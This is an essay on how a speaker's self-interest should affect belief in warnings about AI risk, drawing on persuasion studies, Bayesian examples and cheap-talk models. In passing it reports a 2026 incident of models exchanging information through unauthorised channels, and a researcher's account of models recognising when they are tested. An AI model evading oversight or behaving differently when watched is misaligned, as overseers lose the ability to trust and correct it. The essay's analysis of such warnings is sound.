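The participants in the 1978 experiment had no strong opinion about the river because the researchers had described the issue in a way meant to keep them neutral. Wood suspected that people would reason differently about a claim far from their own view. If they can't believe the facts would lead anyone to such a position, they may suspect bias whatever the speaker's background. A listener who is certain AI takeover is science fiction might therefore look for a hidden motive even in a retired professor with nothing to sell.

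### A criminal who wants stricter courts

A statement against interest is a claim that hurts the person who makes it if people believe it. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how persuasive such statements are by showing students a newspaper interview with a habitual criminal, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, who argued for either stricter or more lenient courts. Other students read the same arguments from a respected official. The criminal persuaded nobody when he asked for leniency, but when he asked for stricter courts he was about as persuasive as the official. A textbook chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly uses the study to illustrate that we tend to trust people who seem to have nothing to gain.

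People who defend AI executives often argue similarly that nobody would call their own product deadly unless they believed it. The students all knew what a criminal wants from a court, but listeners disagree about what an AI company wants from a warning. They will hear the warning as an advertisement if they agree with Serazio that danger sells, or as a confession if they agree with Alexander that danger drives customers away.

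Listeners can adjust for a source's bias instead of fully believing the source or ignoring it. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked people to value hypothetical used cars. Participants saw the standard published price, estimates from people who had examined the car, or both. The estimators varied in their knowledge of cars and were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller, or neutral. The answers fitted a model in which people average the figures, give more weight to an expert's estimate, and adjust each estimate for the bias they expect.

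Suppose the published price is $4,000, and a mechanic who is the seller's friend says $5,000. A listener takes off $400 for the friendship and gives the remaining $4,600 three times the weight of the published price. The listener's estimate is then (4,000 + 3 × 4,600) / 4, or $4,450. Although the listener knows the mechanic is biased, the mechanic's opinion still raises the estimate by $450.

This works because everyone knows that a seller's friend tends to name a high price. Listeners don't agree on which way Amodei's interests would bias his estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. A listener who thinks he is exaggerating to promote Anthropic will adjust the figure downwards, while one who thinks he is playing the danger down to protect a share sale will adjust it upwards. They may end up further apart than if they had ignored his interests.

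### Overestimating self-interest

Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported in 1998 that people overestimate how much self-interest determines what others do. In one study, which the psychology blog Experimental History summarises, they asked undergraduates whether they would give blood and how many of their peers would.

| | For free | For $15 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would give blood | 63% | 73% | 10 points |
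| Estimated share of peers who would | 32% | 62% | 30 points |

The participants expected the payment to make three times as much difference to their peers' answers as to their own. The 10-point difference in their own answers was small enough to be due to chance.

The study was small, but the result has held up. *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (Brick, Fillon and colleagues, 2021) repeated it with 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain. Participants again overestimated the effect of payment, by just under 0.6 standard deviations in both countries. They also overestimated how much people's opinions about smoking policy depended on whether they smoked, by 0.75 standard deviations in one sample and 0.84 in the other.

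The participants probably overstated their willingness to give blood. Experimental History points out that 63% said they would donate for free, while only about 3% of people actually donate. But the finding concerns how much difference the money makes. A review of real payments that the blog cites found no conclusive effect on donations, although the underlying studies were poor.

Miller thought this mistaken theory of other people affects how people explain their own actions, and *Understanding the norm of self-interest* (Ylikoski, 2022) sets out his reasoning. A selfish explanation sounds honest because few people would lie to look selfish, whereas an unselfish one might hide another motive. People who want to avoid suspicion therefore give selfish reasons for unselfish acts. Charities raise more money when they offer donors something in return, such as candles they don't need and wouldn't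 buy in a shop. The candles let people give without having to explain their compassion.

An executive who wants to prevent a disaster may likewise tell shareholders that safety is good for business, because they will find this easier to believe than a wish to protect humanity. A critic can then quote the remark as proof that safety was only a business strategy. If Miller is right, a selfish explanation is also sometimes the conventional one, and we shouldn't assume that it is more candid than the other motives a speaker could give.

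Ylikoski also describes work by Ratner and Miller on why people hesitate to support a cause in which they have no personal stake. Such people feel that it is not their place to speak, and they expect others to think so too. A company insider's job gives them clear standing to speak about AI, but it also gives listeners a reason to distrust them. An outsider avoids that suspicion but may have to explain what AI has to do with them.

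These studies suggest that listeners should be wary when self-interest seems like a complete explanation, because people find it convincing even where it explains little. The studies don't show that a particular executive is unselfish. They measure average errors about small sums and everyday policies, and how people behave over $15 is weak evidence of how someone behaves when billions are at stake.

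### Love for us, hate for them

People also judge motives differently depending on whose side they are on. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked people on both sides of two conflicts how far love for their own group and hatred of the other motivated each side. Their first three studies included 285 American Democrats and Republicans, 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. The table gives the average ratings, which are best compared within a row.

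| Who answered | Whose motives | Love | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | Own party | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| | Other party | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| | Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| | Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Every group said that love motivated its own side more than hate did, and that the reverse was true of the other side, though the Palestinians rated love and hate almost equally as motives for their own side. In a fourth study, Israelis who attributed more hate and less love to Palestinians were also less willing to negotiate, but the correlation was only −0.23.

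In the fifth study, Waytz and colleagues asked 331 Democrats and Republicans about both parties' motives and offered some of them money for judging the other party accurately. Participants without the offer rated the other party higher on hate (5.27) than on love (3.89), while those with the offer rated it higher on love (4.70) than on hate (4.35). People can evidently give more generous answers when they have a reason to. We can't tell whether those answers were also more accurate, since participants may have guessed what the researchers would count as correct. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to respond in a certain way, not an error.

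Some people who argue about AI risk attribute better motives to those they agree with, though many accept parts of what the other side says. Schneier and Sanders attributed the best motives to the faction they agreed with. Sacks saw a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in people who would say they are trying to protect humanity, and some campaigners see only greed in engineers who hope to cure diseases.

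Fear may make this worse. In surveys of Republicans and Democrats, Hughes and Stewart (2025) found that people who felt more threatened rated the other party more negatively but their own party no differently (*The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*). If the same holds for AI, a frightening warning could make its audience more suspicious of anyone who disagrees with it. Someone who fears losing a business to regulation might also become more suspicious of people who support regulation.

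### Winning and losing trust

Risk communication researchers have studied companies, governments and campaign groups as well as individual speakers. In *The Determinants of Trust and Credibility in Environmental Risk Communication*, Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997) found in survey data that trust depended on whether people saw the source as knowledgeable and expert, open and honest, and caring. They concluded that the key to improving trust was to defy a negative stereotype.

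This resembles the case of the lawyer and the river, where the unexpected speech was the persuasive one. The most important thing for a speaker to show would then depend on what people already hold against them. A company might gain most by showing that it cares about something besides profit, a government agency by admitting a mistake it could have hidden, and a citizens' group by showing that it understands the science.

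However, a speaker who keeps defying a stereotype eventually stops surprising people. The first AI company to warn about its own products did something surprising, but after years of warnings from Anthropic, many people expect them, so another may do little for Anthropic's reputation. On this reasoning, a warning from Jensen Huang would now surprise people more than one from Amodei, because Huang has been so reassuring.

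Trust also seems easier to lose than to gain. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked students how various pieces of news about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it. Slovic argues in *The Psychology of Risk* (2010) that trust strongly affects how risky people think something is.

Slovic offered several explanations. An accident happens on a particular day and gets reported, while a year of careful work is hardly an event. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Those who distrust an organisation avoid dealing with it, so they rarely find out if they are wrong.

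If he is right, people who warn about AI have an advantage over people who offer reassurance, whatever the facts. But AI companies can't easily use this advantage, because they have to persuade the public both that the technology is dangerous and that they can be trusted to build it. Each accident that supports their warning also damages their reputation.

A company's reputation can reduce the damage from bad news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reported two surveys about the nuclear power industry and the food supply, in which people's reactions to news depended on how much they already trusted the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad. An admirer of OpenAI could thus read its account of the July break-in as a sign of openness, while a critic would point out that Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion first.

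Trusting a company is different from wanting to regulate it, and people who do one may be less likely to do the other. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which used a 2023 national survey of Americans, found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulating AI, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions. A company that asks for strict rules may therefore find that its admirers see little need for them, while people who distrust it may want the rules without believing anything it says. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future comes close to this second position.

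These are correlations from a survey that predates the events of 2026. They don't show what would happen if a trusted company asked its admirers to support a particular law.

### Who counts as an expert, and which dangers people notice

Listeners who distrust companies can turn to independent scientists, but they may disagree about which scientists are experts. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman studied this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, using three subjects that divide Americans: climate change, nuclear waste disposal, and laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Participants read about scientists with elite credentials and said whether they considered each one an expert. They were much more likely to say yes when the scientist's position matched their own cultural values, according to UPI (2010).

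Kahan concluded that people on both sides respect science and believe it supports their own side. They had counted the experts but left out the ones they disagreed with. This could easily happen with AI, because highly credentialed experts disagree. A listener who wants to quote a Turing Award winner can choose a frightened one, such as Hinton, or a calm one, such as LeCun.

In their 1982 book *Risk and Culture*, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people face far more dangers than they can worry about, so every group selects some to worry about, and its choice tends to support its way of life. The Lele, a people in what was then Zaire, suffered from many tropical diseases but were especially concerned about lightning, infertility and bronchitis. They could blame each of these on someone's misconduct, so the fear helped to uphold the group's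 rules.

Douglas and Wildavsky applied the idea to the American environmental movement. A voluntary group without much hierarchy has trouble keeping its members, and the threat of a catastrophe caused by greedy outsiders gives them a reason to stay. People committed to free markets are more likely to worry about threats to trade and innovation. In AI, by the same reasoning, a close-knit safety community might focus on a disaster that powerful companies are about to cause, while investors might focus on the danger of losing to China.

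The main criticism is that a group can benefit from a fear without holding it for that reason. Environmentalists may have worried about pollution because rivers were dirty. Douglas and Wildavsky accepted that the dangers were real, but critics complained that they attributed environmentalists' beliefs to their social life and paid little attention to the evidence. The theory has also predicted individual opinions poorly. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that measures based on it explained only around 5% of the variation in how risky people thought things were.

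Views on AI risk do not fit a simple political version of the theory either. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 84.2% of Republicans, 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. If party loyalty determined which dangers people notice, we would expect a larger gap, as there is on climate change.

Other attitudes may matter more. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and found that their worries about AI were related to whether they had used a chatbot, how much they trusted science, and whether they preferred caution or unrestricted innovation. This last preference is close to what Douglas and Wildavsky meant by a way of life, though people in either party can hold either view.

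Their theory may also explain whom people blame better than it explains which dangers they notice. Bannon and the progressives who signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence accepted the same danger, but each side could fit it into its existing beliefs about who causes trouble.

### How a warning grows or fades on its way to the public

Most people hear a warning from someone other than the person who gave it. In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, proposed a framework called the *social amplification of risk*. They compared society to a radio network. An event sends out a signal, which passes through "stations" such as scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends. Each station can select parts of the signal, interpret them, and make it stronger or weaker. The public's reaction can then lead to lawsuits, new regulation and lost sales, which may cost far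 more than the original event.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, but it led to stricter rules and made people more hostile to nuclear power in general. Other hazards, such as radon gas in homes, kill many people but attract little attention.

The July break-in spread slowly through this kind of network. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that it was news to most focus group participants in mid-August, about a month after Hugging Face disclosed it. Coxon's resignation reached a huge audience overnight. A person leaving a job for moral reasons is an easier story to pass on than models exchanging information through unauthorised channels, though the break-in was arguably better evidence of what AI could do. Amodei then drew more attention to the break-in in his essay, and Trump tried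 to undermine the warnings as a whole with his "hoax" posts.

Critics have objected that "amplification" implies that someone has measured the true risk and society has distorted it. Nobody has such a measurement for AI, so we can say that the break-in received little attention in August and much more in September, but not which amount was right.

A warning's effect can also change as listeners stop connecting it with its source. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people identical articles under the names of trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. One article, on atomic submarines, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first, but a month later the difference had largely disappeared, because people had come to separate what they had read from who had written it. Later researchers could reproduce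 this "sleeper effect" only under particular conditions, so it is far from certain that a warning from Altman will outlast the suspicion of his motives. But it could, especially among people who hear the warning before they learn why they should doubt him.

How much the speaker matters depends on how closely people are listening. Chaiken (1980) told some participants they would later discuss the subject of a message, and told others they would discuss a different subject. The arguments mattered more to the first group, and the speaker's likability mattered more to the second. A senator's aide preparing for a hearing on AI may therefore read Amodei's proposals closely, while someone scrolling past the headline has little besides their opinion of Amodei to judge by.

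### The focus groups of July and August 2026

The company Engagious ran *dial tests* that allow a rare comparison between reactions to AI warnings from well-known people and reactions to a concrete incident. Participants in these tests turn a dial to show how they react to a message as they hear it. Engagious held one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

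The script for the first round argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the July break-in and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Many participants were horrified, and risks that had looked like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible.

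One explanation is that believing a story about something that has happened requires less trust than believing a forecast. Participants in the second round could form their own opinion of what the models had done if they believed the account, which came from the moderators' script rather than from a company with shares to sell.

The conservatives' reaction is harder to interpret. They may distrust technology executives in general, or these three in particular. Palm and colleagues cite earlier research in which conservatives were less trusting of scientists than other people were, so conservatives may also be less willing to accept warnings on authority. Because the script named all three executives together, we can't tell whether Musk would have done better on his own.

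The comparison also has more serious weaknesses. The groups were small, and Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, so the people in the second round may simply have been easier to persuade. The second script also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which few users believed about themselves, and said instead that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It admitted that the risks sound like science fiction, which may have disarmed some sceptics. Any of these changes could account for part of the improvement. And because the purpose was to find a message that builds support for safety rules, the company had reason to change whatever wasn't working, which makes it hard to isolate a cause.

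The executives' credibility may matter less to campaigners than it seems. In the first round, participants supported six policies, such as government testing of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Engagious recommends starting with present harms, much as the 2025 message test on jobs and children did, before turning to the break-in and future risks. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently.

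Other tests of AI messages also leave the speaker's effect unclear. In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* compared voters' reactions to statements by prominent people with strong opinions about AI. But both the statements and the speakers differed, so a statement may have been popular because of what it said or who said it. In their experiments on distraction, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to different headlines, but they varied the danger, not the person describing it.

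A proper test would give randomly chosen people an identically worded warning from an executive, a departing employee, an academic or a campaigner, and give another group the same warning with no name attached. It would also ask listeners what they thought the speaker stood to gain. Such direct evidence is scarce for AI, and the older experiments can't replace it, because their participants could easily tell what a criminal or a used-car seller wanted.

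## How much a speaker's interest should change what we believe

If someone proved that Amodei wrote his September essay only to raise the price of Anthropic's shares, we would learn nothing about whether AI can escape human control, because that depends on how AI systems behave.

The *genetic fallacy* is accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. The related *ad hominem* argument attacks a person instead of answering their reasoning. Hitchcock writes in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that introductory textbooks usually count the charge of a selfish motive as a fallacy of this kind, but he disagrees with them. Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* includes fair examples of such arguments as well as fallacious ones. So a speaker's interest is sometimes relevant, but it is difficult to work out when.

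### Arguments and testimony

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The book's website answers "No" to the question *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. It argues that debating executives' schemes can't show whether AI research is on track to kill us, and that the danger may be real whether or not talking about it is profitable. Questions about profit can "tell us a little about how much to trust the CEOs", but not much about the dangers themselves.

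This is right about the facts, but the same page also cites a Nobel laureate, a few whistleblowers, hundreds of worried researchers, and Lina Khan, who in 2023 guessed that there was perhaps a 15% chance of AI killing everyone. A reader who gives any weight to these people is relying on testimony, so it is reasonable to ask what they know and what they have to gain. Most readers have to rely on testimony because they will never get to examine an unreleased model.

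According to *Ad Hominem*, a Palomar College teaching page, we are right to worry about a conflict of interest when somebody makes a decision for us. When somebody only offers us an argument, the conflict is "an irrelevant distraction" because the decision is ours.

We can judge an argument without considering the speaker's interest as long as we can check its premises. Amodei argues that misbehaviour which did little damage in July could do a lot in more capable systems, and a reader can look up the July break-in and judge the reasoning. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Most of his readers did not hear these conversations and have only his word for them, so his honesty, his opportunity to hear them and his interest in reporting them all affect how much we should believe him.

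Most warnings about AI rest partly on evidence others can check and partly on the speaker's word. A forecast about next year's models, for example, might combine a published trend with unpublished test results. A listener has reason to discount only the part that depends on the speaker's word.

*It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) examines when it is fair to attack an argument by pointing to the speaker's interests. In one example, Wilma argues that people have exaggerated the problem of acid rain and that dealing with it would cost too much. Bob points out that she sits on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think Bob has made a good contribution, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about her position. She now has to offer more support for her view than someone else would.

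But Bob has not refuted Wilma. She could concede that people expect a coal director to talk like this, then cite an investigation by an independent agency, which Bob ought to read. If he replies that nothing a coal director brings up could ever count, he is *poisoning the well* and leaving them nothing to discuss.

If Wilma instead called acid rain a serious problem, critics could ask why she works for a company that causes it. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, and AI executives are in much the same position. Critics can say that executives who reassure the public are protecting their sales, and that those who warn it are either advertising or being hypocritical by continuing to build the product. A critic who would object to either statement in this way hasn't helped us decide which one is true.

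Krabbe and Walton also describe a complaint unrelated to bias. In 1990 a retired Dutch general tells his family that the Netherlands should send ground forces to the Gulf, and his grandson answers, "It's all very well for you to talk, grandpa!" The general will not have to go. An engineer at an AI start-up might say the same to a professor with a secure job who calls for a halt to AI development. This is a fair point about who should bear the burden of a policy, but it doesn't change how large the danger is.

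Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, especially unconscious ones, can lead people to give weight to an attack on a speaker even when they recognise that it is irrelevant.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A listener can use Bayes's rule to work out how much a warning should change their belief. They compare how likely the speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real with how likely the speaker would be to give it if there were no danger.

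Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. A researcher with no stake would warn about it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Out of 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and the researcher warns in 80 of them. It is not real in the other 900, and the researcher warns in 180 of those. That makes 260 warnings, of which 80 are correct, so a warning raises the listener's belief from 10% to about 31%.

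Suppose the speaker profits from warning, and would warn with a probability of 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.7 if it were not. In 1,000 cases, this speaker gives 720 warnings, of which 90 are correct. A warning raises the listener's belief that the danger is real only from 10% to 12.5%.

The table adds someone who would lose by warning.

| Speaker | Would warn if the danger is real | Would warn if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
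|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| Profits from warning | 90% | 70% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Loses by warning | 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |

The warning from the speaker who profits is weak evidence that the danger is real. A listener who becomes less worried because an executive is worried has made a mistake, unless the executive is more likely to warn about false dangers than about real ones. If the speaker would give the same warning whatever the facts, the listener should stay at 10%.

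Silence from the same speaker is much more informative. Someone who profits from alarm but doesn't raise it probably has nothing to be alarmed about, so the listener's belief in the danger falls to 3.6%. This assumes that the speaker had looked into the danger and had a chance to mention it. The third row covers speakers with the opposite interest, such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia. We learn little from his calm but would learn a lot from his alarm.

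People disagree about which row an AI company belongs in. A listener who thinks fear sells AI will be at 12.5% after Amodei's warning, and one who thinks fear drives customers away will be at 53%. Arguing about the danger won't make them agree until they settle what the company stood to gain.

A speaker's knowledge matters as well as their interest. A stranger who has nothing to gain and knows nothing about AI is as likely to warn about a false danger as about a real one, so the listener should ignore the warning. An executive who profits from warning but has seen the test results can be a better witness. The numbers in the table combine knowledge and interest, and a real listener would have to guess them.

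### How far money shifts drug research

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies. Medicine has the best measurements of how interest affects what people report, because most published trial reports list their funders.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded drug and device studies with studies funded in other ways. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. They had only four papers on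 side effects and could not tell whether the source of funding made a difference.

So if 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, we would expect about 64 out of 100 studies from its manufacturer to favour it. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the drugs researchers test are effective, and that independent studies favour 80% of the effective drugs and 20% of the useless ones. A doctor who reads a favourable independent study should then be 80% confident that the drug works. In the worst case, the manufacturers' extra favourable results all come from useless drugs. Their studies then favour 47% of the useless drugs, and a favourable one should leave the doctor about 63% confident, which is still more than the 50% she started with. The real loss of confidence may be smaller, since companies might choose to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising.

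The bias was also hard to see in any single study. Manufacturers' studies looked as careful as the others on the usual checks, such as whether patients had been assigned to treatments properly. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can influence a result anyway, starting with how it frames the question. For example, a company might test a new drug against too small a dose of an old one and do everything else correctly.

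Results and conclusions also agreed less often in the manufacturers' studies, so a reader would do better to look at the data than at the conclusions. The share of funding that comes from industry also seems to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

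The closest parallel in AI is a company that tests its own model and announces that the model is safe. Its interest in that result is as clear as a drug manufacturer's, and an outsider who finds no flaw in the testing shouldn't feel too reassured. The parallel with warnings is looser, because a warning can both help and hurt an AI company, whereas a drug company always wants its drug to work. The size of the effect may also differ. A forecast of human extinction has nothing to count that is comparable to the recovered patients in a trial, which leaves more room for a speaker's interest to influence the answer.

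### When several people give the same warning

Three independent warnings are much stronger evidence than one. With the invented numbers for the researcher with no stake, one warning raises a listener's belief from 10% to 31%, a second raises it to 64%, and a third to 88%. But if the second and third researchers base their warnings only on the first one's report, the listener should stay at 31%, however many people repeat it.

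Warnings from several people are usually only partly independent. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that three Anthropic researchers, including Coxon and Hubinger, went public on the same night. All three had worked for the same company, and Hubinger was replying to Coxon. If an internal test had misled one of them about what the models could do, it might well have misled all three. Even so, Hubinger's reply added some evidence, because he still worked there and could have kept quiet or disagreed.

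Alexander turns to the mostly academic researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey to find people with no such connection. More than half of them put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, at 10% or more. A company's share price can hardly explain their answers. But they may have read the same papers and followed the same arguments, so a mistake in those arguments would affect them all.

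The same discount applies to reassurance. If ten investors say the fears are absurd because they all heard it on the same podcast, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the podcast itself.

### What a biased expert can still get across

In the Bayesian example the speaker's habits were fixed, but a clever speaker will choose words with the listener's suspicion in mind, and the listener will allow for that. Economists study this situation as *cheap talk*, meaning messages that the speaker loses nothing by sending, that nobody can verify and that don't commit the speaker to anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the classic model.

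Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An executive knows the number, but a legislator does not. The legislator sets the strictness of the rules, also from 0 to 1, and wants it to match the danger. The executive wants the rules to be stricter than that by 0.1, perhaps because they would hold back competitors. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual strictness and the strictness they want.

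The executive can't credibly report the exact level of danger. If the legislator believed every figure, an executive who knew the danger was 0.5 would say 0.6. The legislator would learn to subtract 0.1, the executive would add more to compensate, and the figures would become meaningless.

A rougher message can survive. Suppose the executive says only "low" or "high", and the two of them understand that the boundary lies at some value *t*. After "low", the legislator's best choice is the middle of the lower range, *t*/2. After "high", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + *t*)/2. An executive who finds that the danger is exactly *t* wants rules of *t* + 0.1, and must like both outcomes equally. Otherwise executives just to one side of the boundary would want to send the wrong message. So *t* + 0.1 has to lie halfway between the two choices:

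*t* + 0.1 = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2]

This gives *t* = 0.3. The legislator sets the rules at 0.15 after "low" and at 0.65 after "high". Suppose an executive knows that the danger is 0.2 and would like rules of 0.3. Saying "low", which is true, leads to rules that are too lenient by 0.15, while saying "high" leads to rules that are too strict by 0.35. The executive tells the truth because the only available lie would move the rules too far.

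The two of them cannot add a third message. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives a rule for the boundaries, which implies that each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. The second and third ranges would then be at least 0.4 and 0.8 wide, which together exceed the whole scale.

With only two messages, the boundary between them lies at ½ minus twice the bias. It reaches zero when the bias is 0.25, and at that level or above the executive can't convey anything. The table follows calculations by Heller (2026), in *Cheap talk and strategic communication*. The error is the average squared gap between the rules and the danger.

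| Bias | Most messages that can be credible | Boundaries | Legislator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | Six, closer together at the low end | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.0159 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0308 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 | 1 | None | 0.0833 |

A legislator who hears nothing useful has an error of 0.0833. If the executive's bias is 0.1, the messages "low" and "high" reduce that error by 63%, so a legislator who ignored the executive out of distrust would lose a good deal of information. "Low" is the more precise message because it covers a range of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for "high". As in the Bayesian example, we learn most from people who want alarm when they don't raise it.

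The pair won't necessarily do this well. Wolitzky points out that there is always an equilibrium in which the speaker's words carry no information. If the legislator ignores everything the executive says, the executive has no reason to choose words carefully, and the legislator is then right to ignore what the executive says. Complete cynicism about AI companies could sustain itself this way even if the companies had something to tell us.

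The model leaves out a lot that matters for AI. In the model, the executive knows exactly how great the danger is, whereas real executives are guessing. The legislator also knows the size and direction of the executive's bias, which is what people dispute about Amodei. Ottaviani and Squintani note that deception is impossible in the standard model because the listener can always undo the bias, and they study what changes when some of the audience is naive. Many people who see a headline about extinction will take it at face value or dismiss it without trying to correct for the speaker's bias.

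A speaker may also be more trustworthy on one question than on another. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to take either one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An executive who would exaggerate every danger from AI might similarly be honest about whether cyberattacks or biological weapons are the nearer threat. This reasoning fails if the executive wants people to believe one answer over the other. For example, an executive whose company has unusually good defences against hackers might prefer that legislators worry about hacking.

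Finally, lying usually carries some penalty for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, at one end of a range, and models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie at the other. A post on X is close to cheap talk, while a prospectus is closer to the other end because false statements in it can bring legal penalties.

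### Paying to be believed

When people could easily make a claim without believing it, a speaker can support it with a costly signal, an act that would be too burdensome for someone who did not believe the claim. Heller contrasts cheap talk with a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence, in which able workers find education less burdensome than other workers do. An employer can then use a degree to identify able workers, even if the course taught nothing useful.

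A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if a pretender would refuse to make it. Suppose a cynic expects to gain $1 million in fees and fame by resigning from an AI company with a public warning. If resigning means giving up $2 million in shares, the cynic will stay, so we can infer that a person who resigns has some other reason. If the fees and fame are worth $3 million, the cynic will resign too, and the sacrifice doesn't help us distinguish sincere speakers from cynics.

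Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 is the best-known resignation over AI risk, but it may not have cost him much. Axios observes that researchers who resigned over safety before Coxon, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and presumably left after their shares had vested. Hinton's departure mainly removed a conflict of interest. While he worked for Google, listeners could wonder whether he was promoting its products or avoiding criticism of it, and afterwards they had much less reason to. That makes his later statements more like those of a researcher with no stake, whether or not he lost money by leaving.

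Daniel Kokotajlo risked more, $2 million in shares, when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company. How much his refusal tells us depends on what he expected to lose at the time, not on what happened to the shares later. The refusal is also unusually specific evidence, because someone with no criticism to make could have signed and lost nothing. It suggests that he had something to say about OpenAI and thought it worth a great deal of money. OpenAI knew whether he had signed and could have contradicted him if he had lied about it.

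Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and that shares vest after six. A cynic would presumably have waited two more months before publishing the same posts. Leaving early suggests that he was sincere, though he may simply have been in a hurry. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticised his message as incomplete but accepted that he was acting on his beliefs at his own financial expense.

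Coxon's account is imperfect evidence. The details about the shares come from him, although Anthropic could easily have denied them. He gave up money he did not yet have, which is easier than giving back money already received. His posts also reached a huge audience, which may appeal to a person who wants influence. He said that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which is true, but he still owns shares in OpenAI. As Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI might benefit if Anthropic were harmed. The OpenAI shares are a weak reason to doubt him, though, because he had criticised both companies and a general slowdown would probably hurt both.

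These sacrifices are good evidence that the people who made them meant what they said, but they don't show that those people were right. People have also given away everything they owned because they expected the world to end on a particular date. Alexander quotes Hinton as putting the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%, Kokotajlo as putting it at about 80%, and Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, as putting the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at "50/50". All three left leading companies, so a listener can't use their sacrifices to decide which estimate to believe.

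A sincere belief still counts as evidence when the speaker is in a position to know. Coxon reported that models now recognise when someone is testing them and reason about it, and called this "just a daily fact" of working with them. He had seen this himself, and other researchers can check it. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he was worried about what pressure would lead to later. His lost shares suggest that he is honest, which supports both observations about equally. They give much less support to his forecast of what companies will do.

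### Inspectors and a delayed training run

Companies can send costly signals too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with the embedded evaluators he promised in September. Letting them in takes little, mostly staff time and some risk of leaks. The greater risk to the company is what the evaluators might find. A careless company has much more to fear from an inspection than a careful one, and that difference makes the signal informative.

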